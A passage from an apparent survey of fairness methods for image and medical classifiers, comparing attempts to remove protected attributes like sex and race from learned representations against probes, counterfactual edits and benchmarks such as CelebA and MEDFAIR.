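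The same problem occurs with images. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, trained a small network to classify faces from UTKFace by sex, then trained a probe to predict race from the network's last hidden layer. Always guessing the most common race would be right 42.5% of the time. The probe was right 62.2% of the time after ordinary training and 53.3% after adversarial removal of race information, which suggests that removal eliminated almost half of the usable information.

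A better attack changed that conclusion. The researchers trained a second network to recognise race from images, then learned a transformation that made the censored codes resemble that network's features. A probe on the transformed codes reached 59.4%, so most of the information was still there. Correlation between the task (sex) and the attribute (race) cannot explain the leakage, because the two were almost unrelated in these data. Even when networks were trained on faces of a single race, a probe could distinguish four races with 61% to 62% accuracy. An adversary could not have prevented that, because the training data would have contained no differences in race for it to learn from.

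### What a linear probe can miss

The most common probe is logistic regression, which adds up weighted entries of the code. For example, a code might have two entries, each +1 or −1, with the same sign for women and opposite signs for men. If the two possible pairs within each group are equally common, each entry averages zero in both groups. No weights then help logistic regression do better than guessing, but multiplying the two entries gives +1 for every woman and −1 for every man.

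Song and Shmatikov recovered much more information from adversarially trained networks than an earlier study had. They attribute the difference to the earlier study's use of logistic regression, which was weaker than the adversary used in training. A later classifier, such as a hospital's diagnostic network, might also be nonlinear and use information that a linear probe missed.

A probe can also overstate how much of the protected attribute remains in a representation, because it may be recovering only a task label that correlates with the attribute. Elazar and Goldberg therefore trained and tested their probes on data in which the task label did not predict the protected attribute.

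### How often removal fails

Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind in *10 Years of Fair Representations* (2024), with about 225,000 trained models and 110,000 automated searches for a good probe. Each search tried different types of classifier and settings. The study covered eight methods and six tabular datasets, including census, credit and criminal justice records, but no images. For each method, they increased the weight on removal in steps from 0 to 1.

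Four of the eight methods left the protected attribute decodable well above chance at many or all settings. One used an adversary, one used reversible networks, one matched the groups' distributions, and one was a widely used software implementation of the original 2013 fair representation method. With the other four, decoding accuracy approached chance when the weight on removal was high. These methods either added random noise to the representation or restricted its entries to a few values.

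The study offers a mathematical reason for this division. If every layer of a network maps different inputs to different outputs, then the input can be recovered from the code, and

I(X; A) = I(Z; A)

where X is the input. Training can rearrange the information about A but cannot delete it. The argument is slightly too strong, because a layer with fewer outputs than inputs is not one-to-one for all possible inputs. But it will usually give different codes to the different people in a finite dataset.

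Information can also be present but hard to use. For example, a code might store hair lightness to one decimal place and add 0.001 for women. The third decimal would reveal sex exactly, but it would rarely affect a classifier that labels people blond above some threshold. Rounding the code or adding a little noise would remove the signal. This is why noisy and rounded codes did better, and why Cerrato and colleagues recommend that new methods explain how they reduce information at all.

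The noise in a VAE's random draws protects only users who keep the draws, and most use the means instead, as Creager and colleagues did when their parity gaps on CelebA widened. Locatello and colleagues found that on one version of dSprites, stronger penalties made the entries of the draws less dependent on one another but usually made the entries of the means more dependent. The exception was DIP-VAE-I, which penalises the means directly.

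Representations that reveal a protected attribute can still lead to fairly even decisions. Cerrato and colleagues found that an adversarial method produced nearly equal rates of positive predictions across racial groups on COMPAS, although its codes still revealed race. They suggest that a weak final classifier may be responsible, because when the label and the attribute are correlated, a classifier that predicts the label poorly also separates the groups less. Equal decisions are therefore no evidence that a new classifier built on the same codes would be fair.

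### KINDER

A recent method tries to remove nonlinear traces without an adversary. Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *KINDER*, first convert a representation z into a longer list of cosines:

Φ(z) = √(2/M) · [cos(ω₁·z + b₁), …, cos(ω_M·z + b_M)]

where the ω and b values are random and M is between 128 and 1,024. They average this list within each protected group, find the directions in which the group averages differ, and delete those directions. In the example with matching and opposite signs, the groups had the same average code, but the averages of their cosines would generally differ. KINDER could therefore detect a pattern that logistic regression misses. It needs labels for the protected attribute in training but not for new images.

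Deleting these directions makes the groups' average cosines equal, but the groups can still differ in other ways, such as how much the cosines vary. Higher-order versions also remove some of those differences. The paper proves that the chosen statistics become equal, and that the cleaned representation is fully independent of the attribute only if those statistics identify each group's whole distribution. This condition is demanding, and the proof also assumes exact averages rather than estimates.

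Mogharabin and colleagues tested KINDER's effect on predictions for CelebA smiles, outlines of the optic disc and cup in eye photographs, and glaucoma diagnosis from eye photographs and clinical notes. But tweets, where the protected attribute was dialect, were the only data on which they measured how much of the attribute remained. A measure of dependence that is zero under independence fell by 2.5% with KINDER's first-order version and by 57% with its third-order version. They did not train new classifiers to recover a protected attribute from the image representations, so how much KINDER removed from them is unknown.

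The CelebA results also provide little evidence that the protected attribute was removed. KINDER lowered a combined fairness gap between men and women from 6.6 to 6.3 points and raised accuracy from 91.1% to 92.2%. INLP, an older method that repeatedly deletes the information a linear probe finds, reduced the gap to 3.4 points, but accuracy fell to 85.7% and the gap between age groups rose from 2.7 to 8.5 points. The researchers chose settings for accuracy rather than fairness, which may explain why KINDER changed the gap so little.

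### Sex remains decodable from chest X-ray codes

Sun and colleagues trained chest X-ray networks to separate disease from demographics. They then froze the disease codes and trained small nonlinear networks, called probes, to predict age group, sex and ethnicity from them. The table gives the probes' average accuracy over four diagnostic tasks. Its last column shows how much each method reduced the similarity between the disease codes and the codes of a network trained only to recognise demographics.

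| Method | Age (%) | Sex (%) | Ethnicity (%) | Reduction in similarity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.32 | 86.22 | 62.00 | 0 |
| Resampling | 72.20 | 85.80 | 61.99 | 2.81 |
| GroupDRO | 71.98 | 85.63 | 61.51 | 22.22 |
| DANN | 70.94 | 85.95 | 61.94 | 20.92 |
| Sun and colleagues | 69.43 | 82.50 | 59.35 | 59.04 |

The new method lowered the accuracy of predicting sex from the disease code by only 3.7 points, about as much as its results varied between the four tasks. The paper does not report how accurate a constant guess would be. If men and women were equally common, guessing would give 50%, and the method would have removed about a tenth of the accuracy above chance. By this test, the disease code is not separate from sex.

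The equalized-odds gap narrowed even though sex remained almost as decodable as before, so removing information about sex is unlikely to be the main reason. GroupDRO, which is not designed to remove that information, also narrowed the gap.

Similarity depends mostly on the directions in which codes differ a lot, whereas a probe can also use small differences, like the extra 0.001 in the hair-lightness code. The similarity figures therefore suggest another explanation, which is that the method may have made demographic differences smaller relative to differences in disease, so that the final classifier relied on them less. But DANN reduced similarity nearly as much as GroupDRO without narrowing the gap, so lower similarity is not enough to narrow it either.

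Sun and colleagues did not probe versions of their system with components removed, so it is unclear whether the decorrelation losses or the alignment of patients with the same diagnosis made the attribute harder to decode. A more informative experiment would keep the ordinary network's representation and train only a new last layer on balanced groups, as Kirichenko and colleagues did for CelebA. If this narrowed the gap as much as the full system did, the benefit would have come from how the classifier uses the representation, and separating the attribute would have been unnecessary.

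## Whether ignoring the attribute gives groups equal error rates

A classifier that ignores every feature that marks a person's sex can still give men and women unequal results, as Rule 1 did in the invented studio. Whether this happens with real images depends on why the label and the protected attribute are correlated and what else in the image varies with the attribute.

### When counterfactual fairness implies equalized odds

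Anthis and Veitch (2023) show in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* that a counterfactually fair prediction satisfies equalized odds if it uses only features that the protected attribute doesn't influence and that are related to the attribute only through the true label. Among people with the same label, these features have the same distribution in every group, so predictions based on them do too, as equalized odds requires.

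Their example is a dataset of patients who had laboratory tests. Sick people are more likely to get tested, and so are wealthy people. Among tested patients, sickness and wealth are therefore correlated even if they are unrelated in the population. But equally sick patients have similar test results whether rich or poor, so a classifier that uses only those results has equal error rates for both groups.

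Counterfactual fairness implies other metrics when the correlation has other causes. It implies demographic parity if the records mislabel people more often in one group, as arrest records may, and calibration by group if people enter the dataset because of the features used for prediction. Anthis and Veitch checked this on census income data by simulating a protected attribute and each kind of bias. The table shows the gaps, in percentage points, for a counterfactually fair classifier.

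| Simulated bias | Demographic parity gap | Equalized-odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels in one group | 0.1 | 9.1 | 81.6 |
| Selection by label | 13.2 | 0.2 | 22.3 |
| Selection by features | 14.3 | 7.9 | 0.4 |

In each case, the classifier almost exactly satisfied the metric the theory predicted and violated the other two. The theory assumes that nothing in the model causes the protected attribute or influences both the attribute and the other features. It also assumes that changing the attribute would not change the label, and that no causal effects happen to cancel out.

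Other researchers have linked counterfactual fairness to demographic parity instead. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in a well-known example about university admissions if there are no hidden common causes. According to *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), Rosenblatt and Witter showed in 2023 that the two criteria are essentially equivalent. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects that conclusion. If the two criteria were always equivalent, no informative counterfactually fair classifier could have equal error rates when base rates differ.

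### Edited faces

In a study first presented at NeurIPS in 2024, Jung and colleagues tested the link on photographs. They used InstructPix2Pix, an image editor that follows written instructions, with prompts such as "turn the woman into a man". They edited 720 test photographs from CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair, and 632 from LFW, another face dataset, where the task was to recognise smiles. Each set contained equal numbers of people from every combination of sex and label.

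Five annotators then judged whether each edit had changed only sex-related features. Their guidelines listed facial hair, the Adam's apple, skin texture, jawline, chin shape, brow ridge, cheekbones, lip fullness and hairline. The researchers added make-up to the list because the editor tended to remove it when changing women's faces. The researchers kept an edit if at least three annotators approved it, which left 230 photographs from CelebA and 144 from LFW. In CelebA, the annotators rejected 57% of the edits to women and 80% of the edits to men, so about two-thirds of the remaining originals show women.

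Five other annotators checked the results. In CelebA, they found that the editor had changed the person's apparent sex correctly in 96.5% of the photographs. On average, it had left blond hair, grey hair and smiles unchanged in 96.0%. A small part of any measured disparity may therefore come from faulty edits.

The researchers measured counterfactual disparity on these pairs and the equalized-odds gap, as a maximum, on the regular test photographs. The 47.1-point gap for ordinary training on CelebA must be a difference in how often the classifier recognised blond people, because people without blond hair are far more numerous and a gap that large among them would be impossible with an overall accuracy of 95.5%.

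### Lower disparity without a smaller gap

The most direct way to make a classifier ignore an edit is counterfactual pairing. It adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

λ · (1/N) Σᵢ ‖f(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ′)‖²

Here xᵢ is a training photograph, xᵢ′ is its edited version, f gives the network's raw output scores, N is the number of pairs and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when the network gives both versions the same scores. Jung and colleagues compared pairing against just adding the edited photographs to the training data, and against SenSeI and LASSI, two methods designed to treat similar people similarly. The table shows averages over four runs, with standard deviations for the gaps.

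| Training | CelebA accuracy (%) | CelebA disparity (%) | CelebA gap (points) | LFW disparity (%) | LFW gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.53 | 10.26 | 47.10 ± 5.57 | 18.06 | 7.66 ± 0.49 |
| Edited images added | 95.41 | 4.65 | 44.71 ± 2.57 | 12.15 | 7.86 ± 1.70 |
| Counterfactual pairing | 94.10 | 2.53 | 51.01 ± 1.71 | 9.20 | 8.74 ± 1.43 |
| SenSeI | 95.33 | 8.00 | 52.32 ± 5.26 | 16.09 | 9.23 ± 1.38 |
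| LASSI | 91.07 | 9.69 | 31.79 ± 3.17 | not tested | not tested |

On CelebA, pairing cut counterfactual disparity by three-quarters, from about 24 of the 230 photographs to about 6, but the equalized-odds gap rose from 47.10 to 51.01 points. The rise is uncertain because it is smaller than the standard deviation for ordinary training and corresponds to about seven of the 180 blond men in the test set. There is stronger evidence that the gap did not shrink, even though the classifier had almost stopped responding to the edits. LFW shows the same pattern.

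The researchers also chose the settings for these methods that gave the lowest disparity while keeping at least 98% of the accuracy of ordinary training. Other settings might have given a smaller gap.

### Why LASSI did the opposite

LASSI barely changed the disparity but narrowed the gap by 15 points, while the error rate doubled from 4.5% to 8.9%. Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations*, designed it around Glow, a generator that converts an image into a code and back without losing information. They average the codes of images with and without an attribute, and call the difference between the two averages a. Moving an image's code z along a makes the attribute more or less pronounced. LASSI then trains a representation R to keep all these versions close together, by minimising

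max ‖R(z) − R(z + t·a)‖, over all t between −ε and ε

where ε limits the size of the change. It also adds random noise and uses the results to certify, with high probability, that every version of an image will get the same prediction. When the task was to recognise smiles and the attribute was pale skin, Peychev and colleagues could certify 98.0% of 312 CelebA photographs, compared with 0.6% for a network trained without the fairness loss. Accuracy was 85.9%, against 86.3%.

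The certificate covers only the changes that Glow makes along *a*, and Peychev and colleagues warn that LASSI does not guarantee group fairness. They also avoided using sex as a protected attribute, so the hair-colour test, which did use it, went beyond their experiments.

The way LASSI computes the direction a may explain the reversed result. The average man in CelebA differs from the average woman in hair length and colour as well as in facial features, so a may include all of these. A network trained to ignore changes along a would then lose some information about hair, which could narrow the gap and lower accuracy without making the network ignore a precise edit to the face. But LASSI classifies Glow's codes rather than the photographs, so the difference in network design could also explain the result.

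### The role of hair length

Jung and colleagues attribute the failure of pairing to a third attribute that is correlated with the protected one but not caused by it. In their example, long hair is more common among the women in CelebA, but a beard or a jawline doesn't cause short hair, so the editor is supposed to leave hair length unchanged. A classifier can therefore give the same answer for both versions of every face and still treat long hair as a sign of blond hair.

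To test this, they used a second image editor, SDEdit, to lengthen or shorten the hair in 160 CelebA photographs, 40 from each combination of sex and hair colour. The edit flipped 15.27% of the ordinary classifier's predictions and 20.37% of those of the classifier trained with pairing, a difference of about eight photographs.

An additive model helps to explain this result. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses classifiers in which each cue adds or subtracts a fixed amount of evidence. Suppose blond hair adds 2 points, female facial features add 1.5, male ones subtract 1.5, long hair adds 2.5 and short hair subtracts 2.5. The classifier predicts "blond" if the total is above zero. The table shows the totals for people who really are blond.

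| Blond person | All three cues | Without facial features |
|---|---|---|
| Woman with long hair | 6 | 4.5 |
| Woman with short hair | 1 | −0.5 (wrong) |
| Man with long hair | 3 | 4.5 |
| Man with short hair | −2 (wrong) | −0.5 (wrong) |

Without the facial cue, the network now misclassifies blond women with short hair, because their faces no longer compensate for their hair length. Changing hair length then flips predictions for women as well as men, even though the weight on hair length has not changed. The higher flip rate that Jung and colleagues measured therefore does not prove that pairing made the network give hair length more weight.

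If 90% of the blond women and 10% of the blond men have long hair, the gap in true-positive rates narrows from 90 points to 80, but only because the classifier misses more blond women. In this model, removing the facial cue can only raise the rate for blond men and lower it for blond women, so it cannot widen the gap. For the gap to widen, as it may have done on CelebA, training would also have to increase the weight of hair length or another cue.

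Jung and colleagues think this happens, because networks tend to replace one shortcut with another. They cite *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), which tested which cues networks rely on when several fit the training data equally well. On faces, networks relied more on ethnicity than on sex or age, but none of the three fully explained their predictions, which suggests that the networks also used a cue nobody had labelled.

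Hair length may not be the only replacement for sex on CelebA either. Linear classifiers using the features of the network trained with pairing could predict hair length with 65% accuracy, a fringe with 68% and a hat with 73%. All three are strongly correlated with sex.

Alavi found a similar effect in photographs of birds, where both the background and a watermark were misleading cues. Removing one shortcut can hurt some groups even when it helps the worst group. Training on images with varied backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Varying only the watermark raised worst-group accuracy to 85.8%, but lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. Varying both raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

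Alavi's method for automatically finding and editing shortcuts did not help on CelebA hair colour, where worst-group accuracy was 42.8%, compared with 44.8% for ordinary training. An automatic check had rejected the direct edits of sex, and in two of three runs it rejected every edit. Because the method failed to produce usable edits, the result does not show what happens when a classifier ignores sex.

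### An upper bound on the gap

Jung and colleagues also prove a limit on the equalized-odds gap of any counterfactually fair classifier. Let x_Y be the part of the image that shows hair colour and x_G the part that shows hair length. For any true label y and prediction y′,

|P(Ŷ = y′ | A = 0, Y = y) − P(Ŷ = y′ | A = 1, Y = y)| ≤ Σ P(x_Y | Y = y) · max |P(Ŷ = y′ | x_Y, x_G) − P(Ŷ = y′ | x_Y, x_G′)|

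The sum runs over all values of x_Y, and the maximum over all pairs of hair lengths x_G and x_G′. The right-hand side measures how much the prediction can change when only hair length changes.

The proof relies on the fact that a counterfactually fair classifier doesn't use the facial features. Its predictions for blond men and blond women can then differ only because the two groups have different distributions of hair length. This difference is an average of the effects of hair length, so it cannot exceed the largest of those effects.

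In the example without facial features, hair length alone determines whether a blond person is classified correctly, so the bound is 100 points, while the actual gap is 80. If long hair were equally common among men and women, the gap would be zero but the bound would still be 100. The theorem therefore implies that a classifier that ignores both sex and hair length must have a small gap, but not that a classifier sensitive to hair length must have a large one, or that pairing increases this sensitivity.

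The theorem also assumes that hair colour looks the same in men and women with the same label. The studio violated this assumption by lighting women more brightly. Rule 1 ignored both the face and hair length, so the bound would have been zero, yet the rule misclassified all the dark-haired women and none of the dark-haired men.

Whether hair length counts as a separate attribute depends on what "sex" means. If it means visible facial features, hair length is not one of its effects. If it means being a man or a woman in a society where women more often wear their hair long, the same person might well have had a different hair length if their sex were different. A complete counterfactual image would then change both sex and hair length, and a classifier that responds to hair length would not be counterfactually fair. Anthis and Veitch describe a similar ambiguity for race, where it is unclear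 whether a Black defendant's white counterpart would have grown up in the same neighbourhood or had the same education.

Because of the choice of definition, the CelebA result is evidence against methods that only make a classifier ignore edits to the face, including style-based methods that vary the face. It does not apply to representations with class-conditional invariance, which requires hair length, too, to have the same distribution among blond men and blond women. Jung and colleagues did not test a disentangled encoder or delete part of a code.

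### A controlled test

Jung and colleagues could not vary sex and hair length at will in existing photographs, so they built a dataset in which they controlled the correlations. They divided the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five and trained networks to tell the groups apart. Random noise represented sex, the protected attribute, and appeared in 20% of the images in one group and 80% in the other. A change in contrast represented hair length, and they varied how often it appeared together with the noise.

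Counterfactual disparity stayed low with pairing at every setting, but the equalized-odds gap grew as noise and contrast became more strongly correlated. When noise and contrast matched in 80% of images, pairing lowered the disparity from 17.90% with ordinary training to 2.05%, but raised the gap from 27.46 to 33.23 points. Changing the contrast flipped 41.46% of predictions after pairing and 21.38% after ordinary training.

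This is better evidence for the mechanism than the test with 160 edited faces, because the researchers knew exactly what each edit changed and the gap depended on the correlation they controlled. But the increase over ordinary training is again uncertain, because the gap with pairing had a standard deviation of 7.56 points.

### Distillation from an ordinary classifier

If sensitivity to a third attribute causes the gap, reducing that sensitivity should narrow the gap. Jung and colleagues tried to do this with knowledge distillation, in which a new network, the student, learns to imitate a trained one, the teacher. They used an ordinary classifier as the teacher because hair length affected its predictions less than those of the classifier trained with pairing.

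For each photograph xᵢ and its edited version xᵢ′, the method averages the teacher's two representations and trains the student to match that average for both versions:

tᵢ = ½ (f_T(xᵢ) + f_T(xᵢ′))

L = (1/2N) Σᵢ ( ‖f(xᵢ) − tᵢ‖² + ‖f(xᵢ′) − tᵢ‖² )

Here f_T is the teacher and f is the student. Averaging is meant to cancel the effect of the facial edit while keeping the rest of what the teacher learned. The full method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, also includes the pairing penalty. The table compares it on CelebA with methods designed for group fairness. Reweighting gives some photographs more weight so that sex no longer predicts the label in training. MFD, another distillation method, penalises differences between the groups' feature distributions.

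| Training | Accuracy (%) | Disparity (%) | Equalized-odds gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.53 | 10.26 | 47.10 ± 5.57 |
| Reweighting | 95.16 | 5.50 | 24.21 ± 1.76 |
| MFD | 94.37 | 4.61 | 19.00 ± 6.44 |
| MFD with edited images | 93.78 | 3.87 | 14.36 ± 4.39 |
| Counterfactual distillation, no pairing penalty | 94.12 | 4.31 | 14.11 ± 1.25 |
| Counterfactual distillation | 93.08 | 4.44 | 13.23 ± 1.30 |

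Counterfactual distillation had the smallest gap, and the hair-length edit flipped only 10.85% of its predictions, so a method can have both low disparity and a smaller gap. But counterfactual distillation's lead over MFD with edited images is well within the variation between runs, and the pairing penalty made little difference to either fairness measure.

On CelebA, reweighting roughly halved both the disparity and the gap, with no edited images and about the same accuracy as ordinary training. Making the groups' error rates more equal also made the classifier less sensitive to sex, at least on this dataset. On LFW, reweighting improved neither measure much, while counterfactual distillation lowered the disparity from 18.06% to 7.94% and the gap from 7.66 to 1.88 points.

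On CelebA, the model with the smaller gap made about 50% more errors than the one trained in the ordinary way, which put its test accuracy below the 98% minimum the researchers had set. They do not report error rates for each group, so it is unclear how much of the narrowing came from recognising more blond men and how much from missing more blond women.

On the edited CelebA photographs, counterfactual distillation was more accurate than ordinary training (90.1% against 77.2%) but had a larger equalized-odds gap (21.9 points against 15.9). Pairing had a gap of 62.8 points. These figures come from only 230 images, and the method treats sex as having two values.

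The CIFAR-10 test supports the explanation more directly. The researchers trained students with four teachers and recorded how often changing the contrast flipped each teacher's predictions.

| Teacher | Teacher's predictions flipped (%) | Student's equalized-odds gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with pairing | 41.46 | 12.65 |
| Ordinary | 21.38 | 7.30 |
| Trained by counterfactual distillation | 11.66 | 4.89 |
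| Trained on data where contrast and noise were uncorrelated | 10.81 | 4.01 |

Less sensitive teachers produced students with smaller gaps. But even the student of the most sensitive teacher had a much smaller gap than the 33.23 points for pairing alone, so distillation must also help in some other way. On CelebA, a less sensitive teacher brought no further improvement (14.37 points).

The method also depends on good edits. When 20% of the edited CIFAR-10 training images were faulty, the gap rose from 7.30 to 11.41 points. At 60% it reached 14.94, still below the gap with ordinary training. For CelebA, annotators rejected about two-thirds of the edits to the test photographs, but they did not screen the training edits.

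### Edited medical images

Results on medical images are somewhat more favourable. In *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026) made pleural effusion correlate with sex in CheXpert, then added generated chest X-rays to balance the disease between men and women. In tests on X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, the performance gap between the sexes narrowed slightly, from 2.1 points to between 1.9 and 2.0, depending on how they generated the images. The gap in AUC between age groups also narrowed, from 8.7 points to between 5.2 and 7.7, although they had not tried to balance age.

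Removing the correlation with sex therefore did not increase unfairness by age, which could have happened if the network had switched to age as a shortcut. But this method changes how often each sex has the disease in the training data, so it resembles reweighting as much as training a classifier to ignore an edit.

*CIPHER* (Jia, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a closer equivalent. It produced training images in four ways. One changed a patient's demographic attributes but kept the disease the same. The others changed the disease in an existing image, generated new images with specified demographics, or generated new images without specifying demographics. On chest X-rays from CheXpert, each method used alone narrowed the gaps in AUC only slightly.

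Combining all four narrowed the AUC gap between age groups by 22% and between racial groups by 33%, compared with generating images by disease alone. On MIMIC-CXR, the reductions were 36% and 44%. Changing only the protected attribute was again not enough, but it contributed to a method that worked better. AUC measures how well a classifier ranks sick patients above healthy ones within each group, so two groups with the same AUC can still have different error rates at the threshold a hospital uses.

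## Whether the gains hold against ordinary training and on new data

Researchers who propose a fairness method usually run the competing methods themselves and may tune their own more carefully. For example, FairREAD narrowed the equalized-odds gap in its designers' experiments but widened it when Sun and colleagues ran it. Comparisons by researchers who did not invent the removal methods are therefore better evidence. Results can also depend on the test images. If researchers split one collection at random, the test images carry the same correlations as the training images. Images from another hospital or a deliberately balanced test set may not carry those correlations, and a method that fails on a random split could still succeed on them.

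### Objects in colour and greyscale

In *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) built a test from CIFAR-10 with colour as the protected attribute. In five of the ten classes, 95% of the training images were in colour and the rest in greyscale. In the other five, the proportions were reversed. The test set contained every image in both versions, so colour did not predict the class.

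An ordinary network classified 89.0% of the colour test images correctly. A network trained only on greyscale images reached 93.0% on the same images. The misleading correlation therefore lowered accuracy more than the extra information in the colour images raised it.

Wang and colleagues tested two adversarial methods for removing the attribute. One trains the network until the adversary gives both versions equal probability, and the other trains it to increase the adversary's error. They tested no disentangling method. Their own method uses one shared representation, trains a separate last layer for each version, and adds the two layers' scores.

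| Training | Colour images (%) | Greyscale images (%) | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0 | 88.0 | 88.5 |
| Rare combinations oversampled | 89.2 | 89.1 | 89.1 |
| Adversarial, equal probabilities | 83.8 | 83.9 | 83.8 |
| Adversarial, reversed loss | 84.6 | 83.5 | 84.1 |
| Separate last layers | 92.4 | 91.7 | 92.0 |

Both adversarial methods lost more than four points on each kind of image. They also only partly removed the attribute. A linear classifier could tell colour from greyscale with 99.0% accuracy before adversarial training and 78.2% after it.

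A further experiment suggests why removing colour information reduced accuracy so much. The researchers trained a network only on colour images, so it had no correlation between colour and class to exploit. A linear classifier could still use the network's features to distinguish colour from greyscale images 82% of the time. Features that help to recognise objects apparently also carry colour information, so an adversary that penalises this information makes the classes harder to separate.

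The results on CelebA were similar. Wang and colleagues trained networks to recognise 39 attributes and tested them on 34, weighting the test photographs so that men and women with each attribute counted equally. They measured mean average precision, which is higher when a classifier ranks photographs with an attribute above those without it. Ordinary training scored 74.7%, adversarial training 71.9%, separate last layers 76.3% and oversampling 77.6%. Adversarial training also exaggerated the association between sex and the attributes slightly more than ordinary training did.

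The researchers searched widely for good adversarial settings, but accepted only models in which the accuracy of predicting sex fell by at least one point. Neither of the two methods that beat ordinary training is designed to remove sex from the representation.

However, separate last layers need a lot of data. *Fair Visual Recognition in Limited Data Regime using Self-Supervision and Self-Distillation* (2021) reports that the same method classified only 59.25% of colour images correctly when trained on a reduced version of the skewed CIFAR-10 data.

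### Losses for both sexes on CelebA

These CelebA scores do not show whether accuracy fell for men or for women. Zietlow and colleagues reran several of the methods and reported results by sex, averaged over 13 labels. Their test photographs kept CelebA's usual correlations. In the table, the better-off sex is the one with the higher rate for a given label, and all figures are in per cent or percentage points.

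| Training | Accuracy, better-off / worse-off sex | True-positive rate, better-off / worse-off sex | Equal-opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.66 / 89.52 | 72.29 / 57.09 | 15.20 |
| Reweighting | 93.35 / 89.06 | 67.41 / 59.74 | 7.67 |
| Separate last layers | 93.04 / 88.93 | 75.61 / 66.05 | 9.56 |
| Adversarial | 93.15 / 88.08 | 59.59 / 40.72 | 18.87 |

Adversarial removal lowered accuracy for both sexes, and more for the worse-off sex. It also widened the equal-opportunity gap, which levelling down would at least have narrowed.

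Zietlow and colleagues conclude that existing fairness methods make image classifiers worse for every group. All three fairness methods in the table did lower accuracy for every group. But classifiers with separate last layers detected more of the positive cases in both sexes, with the share in the worse-off sex rising from 57% to 66%. Their accuracy fell because false alarms increased, which could be acceptable if missed cases are the more serious error.

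Their own method generates extra training faces by blending the codes of similar photographs, and it too leaves sex in the representation. With groups defined by sex alone, it raised worst-group accuracy by only about 0.2 points over its baseline and did not narrow the equal-opportunity gap. When they grouped people by sex and label together and concentrated on the weakest group, worst-group accuracy rose from 61.7% to 68.1% and the gap fell from 22.0 to 12.3 points. Overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%.

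### Eleven methods on medical images

Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) ran a broader comparison in *MEDFAIR*, without proposing a method of their own. They trained more than 7,000 models to compare ordinary training with ten other methods on ten medical datasets, including chest X-rays, skin photographs, eye images and brain scans. They gave each method 20 tuning runs per combination of dataset and protected attribute, and repeated the final training with three random seeds.

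Two of the methods, ODR and EnD, use disentanglement. ODR, Sarhan and colleagues' method, keeps task and attribute codes at right angles. EnD uses an information bottleneck to separate the attribute from useful features. Three others, LAFTR, CFair and LNL, remove the attribute with an adversary or a similar penalty. SWAD has no fairness objective and needs no labels for protected attributes. It averages a network's weights over many training steps, which tends to improve performance on unfamiliar images.

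The main measures were overall AUC, AUC in the worst group, and the difference in AUC between the best and worst groups. The table gives average ranks among the 11 methods, where 1 is best. For the tests on new data, the researchers trained models on one chest X-ray collection and tested them on another, or trained them on brain scans from one type of scanner and tested them on scans from a stronger one.

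| Method | Matching data: overall / worst group / gap | New data: overall / worst group / gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.63 / 5.12 / 5.64 | 3.81 / 3.88 / 5.94 |
| ODR | 4.74 / 4.79 / 5.71 | 5.06 / 5.12 / 4.81 |
| EnD | 8.33 / 8.19 / 5.35 | 8.50 / 6.81 / 5.44 |
| LAFTR | 5.25 / 4.55 / 5.58 | 5.38 / 6.38 / 8.19 |
| CFair | 6.22 / 6.60 / 6.38 | 7.00 / 7.19 / 6.25 |
| LNL | 7.80 / 7.05 / 5.64 | 7.62 / 7.88 / 4.19 |
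| SWAD | 2.80 / 2.79 / 6.41 | 1.38 / 1.75 / 6.00 |

No method was significantly better than ordinary training on overall AUC, worst-group AUC or the gap between groups, on either matching or new data. On matching data, ODR performed about as well as ordinary training. EnD ranked last on that data for overall and worst-group AUC but second for the gap, as one would expect from levelling down. LNL showed a similar pattern on new data, ranking first for the gap but poorly for AUC.

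On new data, the lack of significant differences is only weak evidence against a benefit, because there were just eight comparisons. By the standard formula for the researchers' test, two methods' average ranks had to differ by about 5.3 places to count as significantly different. Ordinary training had an average rank of 3.81 for overall AUC, so even a method that came first every time would have led it by only 2.81 places. The results therefore cannot rule out a benefit, though they show little sign of one for disentanglement or adversarial removal.

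Results for individual datasets better show how large the harm can be. On 16,012 skin photographs, ordinary training produced a gap of 3.7 points between skin types. All ten alternatives produced larger gaps, from 5.1 points to 11.5 for EnD, and only SWAD improved AUC for the worst-off skin type. On 384 eye scans, however, ODR and EnD raised AUC in the worse-off age group from 91.4% to about 99%.

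Some of the age results are hard to interpret. On CheXpert, four methods had an AUC between 55% and 61% in the worst age group, while the rest had at least 78%. Overall AUC was similar for all of them. ODR was among the higher-scoring methods on CheXpert but among the lower-scoring ones on MIMIC-CXR. Perhaps the researchers divided patients into fewer age groups in some runs, which would raise the worst-group AUC without any change in the classifier.

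Zong and colleagues also found that researchers can make ordinary training fairer by changing how they choose which version of a network to keep. Researchers train many versions and usually keep the one with the best overall score on validation images. Keeping the one with the highest worst-group AUC, among those where no group could gain without another losing, significantly improved the worst group's results on test images without significantly lowering overall AUC. A new method can therefore appear fairer than ordinary training only because its designers selected models by a different rule.

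The researchers suspect that removal methods fail because each addresses only one cause of bias, while real datasets combine several, such as unequal group sizes and wrong labels. *FairMedFM* (2024) extends this kind of benchmark to large pretrained networks, including 11 for classification, but includes only three mitigation methods for that task.

### An argument that removal is futile on matching data

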